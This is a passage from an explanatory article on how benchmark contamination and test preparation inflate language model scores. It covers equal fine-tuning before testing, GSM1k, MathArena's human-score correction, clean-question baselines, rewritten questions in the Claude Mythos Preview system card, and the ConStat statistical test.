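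1. Collect practice data for the task. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from other benchmarks' training sets. For GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems with solutions.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same practice data, going through it three times.
3. Test every model again on the original benchmark.
4. Refit the regression to the new scores.

After this, the difference between the newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer significant. Many of the older models had risen from chance level by more than ten points, while the newer ones had gained little.

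To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than newer models lead older ones, and the lead disappeared once both groups had the same further training. The table gives each gap in points, including the results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

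| Groups compared | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Bilingual and mainly English models | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Newer and older chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

Fine-tuning may have closed the gap by damaging the newer models. The standard settings did lower the scores of several of them, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, so the researchers fine-tuned those more gently. As a check, they also gave every newer model its best learning rate (the size of each training step) and kept the original rate for the older ones. This turned the older models' half-point lead on MMLU into a half-point lead for the newer models. They did not report the same check for GSM8K.

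The GSM8K result is also less precise than it looks. A related regression estimated that newer models had zero advantage after fine-tuning, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so the data are still compatible with an advantage of about 6 points, a third of the original gap. On MMLU the standard error was 0.9 points, so the advantage could still be a point or two.

A zero average also doesn't rule out that an individual model gained from leaked questions. About twenty of the 56 models count as newer. If one of them had gained 20 points this way, the average would rise by about one point, and this regression would not detect it.

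### The same questions without the options

The argument against contamination as the main cause depends on a change of question format. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use a cloze format. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one, without showing the model a list of options.

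When ARC and HellaSwag questions were not presented as multiple choice, newer models had almost no advantage over older models with the same training compute: the gaps were 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the advantage rose to 12.0 and 11.4 points. It fell to 1.4 and 0.9 after they trained every model on multiple-choice questions. When they removed the answer options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage on that benchmark fell to 0.8 points.

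A model that had memorised the answers should do well in either format. Contamination could still explain the results if models had memorised only the option letters, but that would have to be true of three benchmarks. GPQA, a set of expert science questions, adds to the evidence because its creators restrict access to the questions. Newer models led on GPQA by 1.4 points before the adjustment and 0.2 after it.

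Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili later measured the effect of preparation directly in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They took a partly trained model with 1.9 billion parameters and finished its training twice, for the same number of steps. The only difference was that one version's training mixture included 7% instruction data.

| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
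|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 57.8 |

The gains of about 7 points on MMLU and 16 on GSM8K are close to the newer models' advantage in the regression. This is only one small model, but nothing else differed between its two versions, which the comparison by date cannot guarantee. The fall on HellaSwag is harder to interpret, because instruction data raised the HellaSwag score by 18 points in the pair of models that Bilibili released.

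### Rankings and jumps after the adjustment

Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Meta's Llama 2 at every level of compute, and every model in the older Pythia family scored at chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The 56 models moved an average of 4.8 places in the rankings on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved 21 places.

Apparent progress also shrank. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew one curve through the best scores at each level of training compute for models from before the cutoff, and another for all models. The area between the curves fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. This measures only progress per unit of training compute, so it leaves out reductions in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took similar compute to train, but it takes much less compute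 to run.

The fine-tuning also moved the jumps. On MMLU, older models began to beat chance at ever smaller scales as they practised:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. The starting point fell by a factor of more than 20. On GSM8K, it fell by a factor of about 17 after 320,000 practice problems.

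This helps to explain why the jump on MMLU remains under smoother marking, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found. Scores rose more smoothly in the cloze format. Small models apparently know some of the answers before they can handle a list of options. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found the same order within a single training run. The model could complete factual statements after 70,000 steps and answer open questions after 85,000, but it needed 99,000 steps for multiple choice and 868,000 for multiple-choice questions with a negation.

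Preparation does not account for every jump. Bilibili's model rose from about 26% to 33% on MMLU within 200 billion tokens during the main phase of its training, although the data mixture had not changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain the rise.

### When preparation is part of the skill

Newer models score unusually high when they are compared with older models on training compute alone, but they no longer stand out once all the models have had the same practice for the test. How much this discredits the newer models' original scores depends on what models learn from that practice.

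On MMLU, practice seems to have taught models mostly the format. The benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, and the cloze results show little difference in knowledge between newer and older models of equal compute. Removing the effect of practice therefore clearly improves the comparison.

For GSM8K, however, the six hundred thousand worked problems used in fine-tuning teach a model maths as well as how to lay out an answer. If the newer models had learned more maths during pretraining, training on these problems would help the older ones catch up, and the gap would close just as it did. In causal terms, preparation is a mediator between a model's date and its score, and equal fine-tuning blocks that path. The result supports the claim that the newer models' lead comes from something a few hundred thousand maths problems can also supply, but it doesn't show that they were no better at maths.

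The method also assumes that practice has diminishing returns. Fine-tuning gives every model the same amount of extra practice, so a model that started with more still has more at the end. Suppose one model had already seen 50,000 maths problems and another had seen none. After 600,000 more, they have seen 650,000 and 600,000, and the difference should hardly matter. If practice kept helping at a constant rate, the original performance gap would remain. The gap closed, which is some evidence for the assumption.

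Practice did not always close the gap between newer and older models on harder tests. The newer models' lead fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining leads were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data were too different from these tests, since most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This explanation is plausible, but researchers could offer it whenever a gap remains, so the method needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as relevant practice.

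Some advantages of better training data can last even when models receive the same later training. *DAiSy* (2026) presents a method for selecting pretraining data and tests whether its benefits survive instruction tuning. Models with 720 million parameters received one to five rounds of the same tuning. When tested in the chat format used for the tuning, those pretrained on selected data stayed ahead by 2.0 to 4.8% on average over seven reasoning benchmarks. The tuning used general instructions instead of practice for each benchmark, so it did less to even out differences between models than the method above.

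Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call the adjusted score "model potential". They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed much better across benchmarks after equal fine-tuning. The whole table of scores could be closely approximated using one number per model and one per benchmark. They recommend the procedure as a default but accept that direct testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready for deployment. Potential matters to a company choosing a base model to fine-tune, while the unadjusted score, including the effect of any preparation, matters to a company that will use a model as it comes.

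### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Equal fine-tuning is hard to apply to these models because the results depend heavily on the choice of practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset was used.

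Wang and Heckel replaced the practice data with reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, without access to the correct answers, and is rewarded for responses that match its most common answer. Because training on test questions could be contamination, they also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

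In published scores, reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. That lead almost vanished after the two stages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters shows how this can happen. After the two stages, its base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while the version trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The original score of 0.6% clearly understated what the base model could do.

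The method therefore carries over, but the objection about GSM8K is stronger here. The second stage is reinforcement learning on maths problems, which several of the reasoning models had also received. If such training improves reasoning, it improved the base model too, so the gap would close even if it reflected better reasoning. The result does show that a short period of training without answer keys closes most of the gap.

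The test conditions may also have favoured the base models. The "before" scores came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which could cut off models that reason at length. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a group trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead.

Wang and Heckel also found large effects outside maths. On a test of clinical diagnosis, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after the two stages. A score below chance need not reveal hidden knowledge if a model also loses marks for unusable answers. The first stage was essential on this test. Without it, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The method is unsuitable for writing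 code, where agreement between attempts is a poor sign of correctness.

### Closed models

The regression needs each model's training compute, and the 56 models qualified only because their number of training tokens was known. Outsiders usually have to estimate the training compute of a closed model. If the true compute is $k$ times the estimate, the model will appear to beat its baseline by $\alpha \log k$. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. A model trained with 2.3 times the estimated compute would then have a residual of about 7.3 points, as large as the newer models' whole advantage on MMLU.

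Even an exact figure for pretraining compute leaves out other sources of ability. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from standard pretraining datasets while they answered. This raised MMLU scores about as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have. The figure also excludes compute spent on reinforcement learning and, when a model learns from a stronger one, the compute used to train the stronger model.

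A model's preparation for a test is also hard to observe. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it without the training data. Fine-tuning the models equally before comparing them removes the need to know how each was prepared, but it requires the models' weights or a service that lets customers train them.

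The date cutoff is also becoming less useful. It worked because many models from before November 2023 had little preparation. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models now receive instruction data before their final stage of training. Comparing two recent models by date would therefore reveal little about preparation, because both have probably had plenty.

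## Scores on published questions compared with scores on newly written ones

An evaluator can also set a baseline without comparing models, by writing new questions that closely resemble the published ones and giving the same model both tests. The model's score on the new questions is the baseline, and the residual is its score on the published questions minus that baseline. Practice with this kind of question should raise both scores about equally, so its effect largely cancels out. If the two tests are equally hard, what remains is the gain from having seen the published questions or very similar ones.

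### GSM1k

The best-known test of this sort comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, spent about $180,000 on a copy of GSM8K called GSM1k. They made it in three steps:

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took the same number. They were not allowed to use language models.
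2. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. After this and a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 problems were left.
3. The researchers removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models find big numbers harder. This left 1,205.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports three checks of whether GSM1k, its newly written test, is like the published GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. The third check used models too old to have seen GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either test, which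 is too little to show which test is harder.

Between April and July 2024 they compared 63 models, and 52 of them did worse on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
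| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded scores. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both tests.

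For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of the drop is about 2 points, so most of the smaller drops could be due to chance. After a Bonferroni correction for 63 tests, only six of the drops remain significant. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns within model families than on single models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. By June 2024 the best models had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a gap. The researchers also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which its questions would no longer count as new.

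### Other explanations for a drop

A model's score can fall because the new test is harder:

$$\text{drop} = \text{inflation of the old score} + \text{extra difficulty of the new test} + \text{chance}$$

One model's drop isn't enough to separate these terms. Human solving times suggest that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8k, but with 14 people, the margin of error on the difference in problems solved is about three-quarters of a problem. People could still be slow enough on the new problems to solve a tenth fewer in the same time.

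Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores gives better evidence. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B scored within two points of each other on GSM8K, so if the new questions were simply harder, both scores should have fallen by a similar amount. On the new questions, Phi-2's score fell by 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B's by less than one.

The flat results of the strongest models are less informative. If extra difficulty alone had lowered Phi-2's score from 56.6% to 50.4%, the same shift on the logit scale would have lowered GPT-4o's from 93.1% to 91.3%. GPT-4o actually scored 92.9%, which is less than two standard errors above 91.3%.

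The drops also depend on the prompt. The main results used worked examples from GSM8K's training set. When Zhang and colleagues used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and one version of Phi-3 went from a drop of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.5. A DeepSeek maths model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt, so the first had probably led it to write right answers in a format that the marking program rejected. Math-Shepherd dropped by about 7 points under both prompts, so its result is one of the more convincing.

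To find out whether leaked questions caused the drops, they measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a question and $c$ is the number of characters, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract calls the same number $r^2$, which would make the correlation 0.6.)

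This supports leakage as one cause, but there are large exceptions. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the GSM8K text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that the reward model used to grade solutions during its training passed on information about the GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and showed almost no drop, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Developers may also have caused drops without any leaked question, by collecting training data similar to GSM8K or by choosing which version of a model to release based on its GSM8K score.

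Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, which is hard to explain by leakage alone. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for only its largest model. They suggest that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the absence of a drop shows that leakage did not raise the score much, but leakage may still have occurred.

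### Correcting for difficulty with human scores

Contest problems come with better evidence about difficulty, because many people have already tried them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on maths contests within hours or days of each one. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the US exam, and of HMMT, a harder contest organised by universities. The 2024 problems had been online for about a year. (Their definition of contamination is broad, and includes using benchmark scores to tune or select a model.)

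They assume that contestants at the same rank in two years are about equally able, so that any difference in their scores comes from the exam. Let $F_{2025}(x)$ be the share of contestants who scored below $x$ in 2025, and define $F_{2024}$ in the same way. A model that scores $x$ on the 2025 exam then has an expected 2024 score of

$$F_{2024}^{-1}\big(F_{2025}(x)\big).$$

Suppose a model scores 50% on the 2025 exam and beats 90% of the contestants. In 2024, a contestant needed 60% to beat the same share, so the model's expected score on the 2024 exam is 60%. If it actually scores 75%, the raw gap is 25 points. The easier 2024 exam accounts for 10 of them, leaving a residual of 15.

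Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the human line on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. This suggests contamination, since a general mismatch between people and models should have appeared in both contests.

The correction only works if a change that makes an exam harder for people makes it harder for models by the same amount, which is probably not exactly true. Across four contests, the models solved an average of 64.5% of the algebra problems and 48.8% of the combinatorics problems. Suppose people found the two topics equally hard, and five of the 30 problems on the 2024 exam had been changed from combinatorics to algebra. Human scores would stay the same, but the average model would gain $\tfrac{5}{30} \times 15.7 \approx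 2.6$ points. QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 29.7% of the algebra problems and 7.9% of the combinatorics problems, would gain about 3.6 points. A change of topics could therefore explain part of a 10-point residual, but little of a 40-point one.

The exams are also short. Each model answered 30 problems four times, and Balunovic and colleagues treat the 120 answers as independent, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points for a model that scores 50%, and about 13 points for the difference between two exams. The true margin is probably wider, because four attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A residual of 10 points for one model could therefore be due to chance. Many models lie above the line, but this is weaker evidence against chance than it may seem, because they all answered the same problems.

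A new exam can still contain old material. The researchers found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem online. They judged that these problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. If models benefited from them, the 2025 scores were too high and the residuals understate the inflation on the 2024 exam.

### Questions that do not appear in the training data

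An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the benchmark's questions and use the ones that don't appear as the new test. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, did this for 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Meta's first Llama family and three from the Pythia family. They define a model's estimated performance gain as its score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean questions. Since the whole score is a weighted average of the two parts,

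$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}} = c\,(S_{\text{flagged}} - S_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $c$ is the share of questions that the search flags as contaminated.

The analyst searches for strings of at least $n$ tokens that a question shares with the training data, scores each question from 0 to 1 by how much of it matches, and flags every question above a threshold. The length $n$, the matching rule and the threshold determine which questions count as clean, and they can change the gain a great deal.

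On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model correctly answers 80% of the 200 leaked questions, 35% of the 400 unleaked long questions and 65% of the 400 unleaked short ones, for 56% overall. Long questions are more likely to share a stock phrase with the training data.

| Search | Questions flagged | Score on the clean questions | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, finds only 50 of the leaked questions | 50 | 54.7% | +1.3 |
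| Accurate | 200 | 50% | +6 |
| Loose, also flags every long question | 600 | 65% | −9 |

The loose search finds every leaked question, but the clean questions that remain are the easy ones, so contamination seems to have lowered the model's score.

Singh and colleagues found that many developers had required too long a match when searching training data for test questions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 67.9% of questions shared a string of eight tokens with Llama's training data, but 33.8% shared one of ten. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain never exceeded about 4 points with strings of ten or more tokens, but it was higher with strings of eight.

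The matching rule mattered even more on maths. Three of the four rules add up all the matching strings in a question, and no model showed a significant gain on GSM8K or MATH under any of them. Word problems are full of common phrases, so these rules can wrongly flag questions as leaked. Under the fourth rule, which counts only the longest match, all four Llama models showed significant gains on GSM8K and three of them did on MATH.

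With the best rule for each benchmark, the estimated gain for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. "Best" here means the rule and threshold that gave the most statistically significant gain. Trying many definitions of "clean" and keeping the one with the clearest effect tends to exaggerate that effect, much as trying several baselines raises the false-positive rate. The researchers also concede that a poorly chosen rule could be rated best simply because it flags easy questions. One safeguard is to check whether models trained on other data also do better on the flagged questions. ConStat, a contamination test, similarly uses reference models to correct for difficulty.

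*BenchChecker* (October 2026) applies the clean-question baseline to coding agents. It removes contaminated cases from two collections of real software bugs and recalculates the scores of the ten leading entries on each. On SWE-bench Verified, the seven entries that used Claude 4 models lost between 8% and 11% of their scores. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average loss was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones.

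*BenchChecker* takes this as evidence that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. But the losses it compares are relative, and harder bugs can have a larger relative loss even when their scores are inflated by fewer points. For example, a fall from 60% to 48% is a loss of a fifth (12 points), while a fall from 20% to 12% is a loss of two-fifths (8 points).

### Rewritten questions and Claude Mythos Preview

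In April 2026, Anthropic tried both approaches in the system card, a report on abilities and risks, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It searched the model's training data for material from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered out the benchmark's images, but most of its question-answer pairs remained.

They then made a "remix" of 100 items by changing each question or chart so that the right answer changed too. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the remix than on the originals. *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the remix. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to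 have contributed meaningfully to its model's score.

The result is good evidence against simple recitation, because a model that repeated memorised answers would score far lower on the remix. Smaller effects are harder to exclude with 100 items. If the results on the two versions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 points lower on the remix to 12 points higher. The true interval is probably narrower because the items come in pairs. Memorisation could therefore have inflated the score by several points, but that would explain only part of Mythos Preview's lead on the full benchmark, where it scored 86.1% without tools and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5%.

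All three models also did better on the remix, which is a little odd. Having seen the original questions should not make a model do worse on them, so either this was chance or the remix was easier. An easier remix can hide contamination. If the remix were 7 points easier and leaked answers had raised the original score by 5, a model would score 2 points higher on the remix, which is about what happened. Anthropic describes the two sets as approximately equal in difficulty but gives no human scores that would test this.

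A remix also can't detect knowledge that helps with both versions. A model that remembers a chart, or the paper it came from, can use that memory to answer a different question about it. Balunovic and colleagues had raised a similar objection to altered maths problems, which still call for the same reasoning as the originals, so they preferred entirely new contests. The Mythos Preview card includes one, the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, held after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, so at least in maths a large improvement also appears on new problems.

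For three versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic compared models' scores after removing problems whose fixes may have been memorised. A Claude model compared each attempted fix with the official one and estimated the probability that the model under test had memorised the official fix. Anthropic removed a problem if this probability exceeded a threshold for any attempt by any of the compared models, and repeated the comparison across the whole range of thresholds. At the reference threshold, which removed 8–15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead before any problems were removed ranged from about 10 to 24 points, so memorised fixes can't account for most of the improvement.

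Adding the suspect problems back hardly changed Mythos Preview's score, so its estimated performance gain was close to zero, but it lowered the scores of the two older Claude models. The suspect problems were evidently harder than the rest, yet Mythos Preview solved them about as often as the other problems. According to the card, this is consistent with its having memorised some of them. A gain of zero can therefore hide memorisation when the suspect problems are difficult, and here only the comparison with other models revealed that possibility.

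Some benchmarks can't be rewritten fairly. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with pictures, in its training data. It could make equally difficult variants for only a few of the questions, mostly those about charts, and these would not have represented the whole test. Anthropic therefore left the benchmark out of the card.

New questions can also serve as a baseline for testing whether models have memorized published ones, even if the two sets differ in difficulty. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asks models to guess a hidden answer option, which should be difficult unless they have seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, perhaps because the options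 followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

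## ConStat: contamination judged against reference models and a second benchmark

Comparing several models can help show whether a score drops on new questions because of contamination or because the questions are harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. It predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another, using about twenty other models to estimate how the two scores are related, and treats a score well above the prediction as contamination.

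### Contamination defined by its effect

Contamination usually means that test questions, or rewordings of them, were in the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues object that text from the whole internet includes examples of almost any task, so it is unclear where contamination begins. They add that outsiders can rarely inspect the data. The usual definition also doesn't cover developers who never train on a test but release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

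ConStat defines contamination as performance that is inflated on one benchmark and does not carry over to a similar one, whatever the cause. By this definition, a model can be contaminated without having seen any of the benchmark's questions. Even a model that saw all of them is clean if it would have scored just as well without seeing them.

The similar benchmark is called the reference benchmark, and there are three kinds:

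- **Rephrased questions** ask the same things in different words. An excess over these suggests that the model memorised the exact wording, which the paper calls syntax-specific contamination and considers the worst kind.
- **New synthetic questions** imitate the originals. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 for each benchmark after seeing examples. An excess over these is sample-specific contamination.
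- **A different public benchmark** tests the same skill. The paper pairs GSM8K with MathQA (multiple-choice maths problems), ARC Challenge with SciQ (science questions), and HellaSwag with LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). An excess over these is benchmark-specific contamination, the mildest kind.

All the rephrased and synthetic questions together cost about $300 to generate, compared with about $180,000 for GSM1k.

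### From a reference score to an expected score

Let $F_D(x)$ be the share of reference models that score at most $x$ on the original benchmark $D$, and let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the same share on the reference benchmark. A model that scores $x$ on the reference benchmark has an expected score on the original of

$$H(x) = F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

and its excess is $\delta = S_D - H(S_{\text{ref}})$, where $S_D$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ are its two scores. So a model that beats 70% of the reference models on one benchmark should beat about 70% of them on the other. MathArena's correction for exam difficulty uses the same formula with human contestants. Using models instead avoids the problem that a change in a test may affect people and models differently.

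In the paper's illustration, two models both score 72.1% on the original benchmark. The first scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which gives it an expected score of 37% on the original, so its actual score is about 35 points above expectation (p = 0.01%). The second scores higher on the reference benchmark, so its expected score is 68%. Its actual score is only about 4 points above that, which could easily be chance (p = 30%). Comparing the first model's two scores directly would have shown a gap of only 12 points, because the reference benchmark is much easier than the original.

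With only twenty reference models, the formula gives a staircase instead of a smooth curve. ConStat smooths it as follows:

1. Rank the reference models by their scores on the original benchmark, and rank them again by their scores on the reference benchmark.
2. Pair the lowest score in one ranking with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair can therefore combine scores from two different models.
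3. Add an imaginary model that guesses at random, to anchor the lower end.
4. Fit a smoothing spline, a flexible curve $H$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \big(y_k - H(x_k)\big)^2 + \lambda \int H''(x)^2\,dx.$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the $k$-th lowest scores on the reference and original benchmarks. The sum penalises the curve for missing the points, and the integral penalises it for bending. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, and ConStat chooses it by cross-validation, which estimates how well the curve would predict points left out of the fit.

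If each model's two scores stayed paired, random differences between them would flatten the fitted curve, so ConStat ranks the scores on each benchmark separately. A flatter curve would give a model that was strong on both benchmarks too low an expected score, making it look contaminated. In simulations, a version of ConStat without the separate rankings gave too many false alarms for this reason. Comparing raw scores failed when one benchmark was harder, and adjusting only for the averages and standard deviations failed when the relation between the scores was curved. ConStat's p-values remained reliable in every scenario, although Dekoninck and colleagues had chosen each scenario to make one of the alternatives fail.

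ConStat estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples, with replacement, from both the questions and the reference models, then repeats the analysis on each sample, including fitting the curve. The variation in the results reflects chance in both the choice of questions and the choice of reference models.

The lower 95% bound on the excess is $2\hat\delta - \hat\delta^*_{0.95}$, where $\hat\delta$ is the original estimate and $\hat\delta^*_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the resampled estimates. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K, compared with synthetic questions, the estimate is 8.25 points and the lower bound is 4.48, which implies a 95th percentile of about 12.0. Only 5% of resampled estimates therefore exceed the original by more than about 3.8 points, and the bound relies on the assumption that the original rarely exceeds the true excess by more than that.

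### Models contaminated on purpose

To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 70 models on benchmark questions, starting from Phi-2 and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They varied the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and other settings. They trained some models on the original questions and others on rephrased ones. Nine models ended training with a sudden rise in loss and were unusable, which left 61.

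Each model trained on only half of a benchmark, so the amount by which it scored higher on that half than on the other shows the true inflation. ConStat's estimates from synthetic questions followed the true values closely ($r^2 = 0.94$). With synthetic questions, it detected 98.4% of the 61 models. With rephrased questions, it detected 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on the originals. The best rival method detected 70.5% and 84.8% of the same two groups, even after the researchers had tuned its threshold on questions they knew to be clean.

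The table shows five of the models fine-tuned on GSM8K, with all figures in points.

| Model and training | True inflation | Excess over rephrased questions | Excess over synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original questions, 5 passes | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, rephrased questions, 5 passes | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, original questions, 1 pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, original questions, 5 passes | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
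| Phi-2, original questions, 5 passes at a low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The Llama 2 model trained on rephrased questions gained 50 points, but it scored slightly lower than expected when ConStat used rephrased questions as the baseline. With synthetic questions as the baseline, ConStat missed only one of the 61 models, the last Phi-2 model.

Although the correlation is high, the estimates from synthetic questions are biased slightly upward. They exceed the true inflation for 17 of the 18 GSM8K models, and the average error across all 18 is +3.6 points. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on half of GSM8K also helped with the other half, which has the same style, but helped less with GPT-4 Turbo's imitations. An error of this size hardly matters when the inflation is 80 points, but it would be a large part of an 8-point excess.

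The test also provides little evidence about false alarms with synthetic questions, because all 61 models were contaminated. The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from the simulations, in which the clean model under test always had exactly the same ability on both benchmarks.

### The same models under three baselines

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested their 20 reference models, which came from well-known developers. They checked each model for contamination using the other 19 as references. This required 220 tests, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a correction that aims to keep the expected share of flags that are false below 5%.

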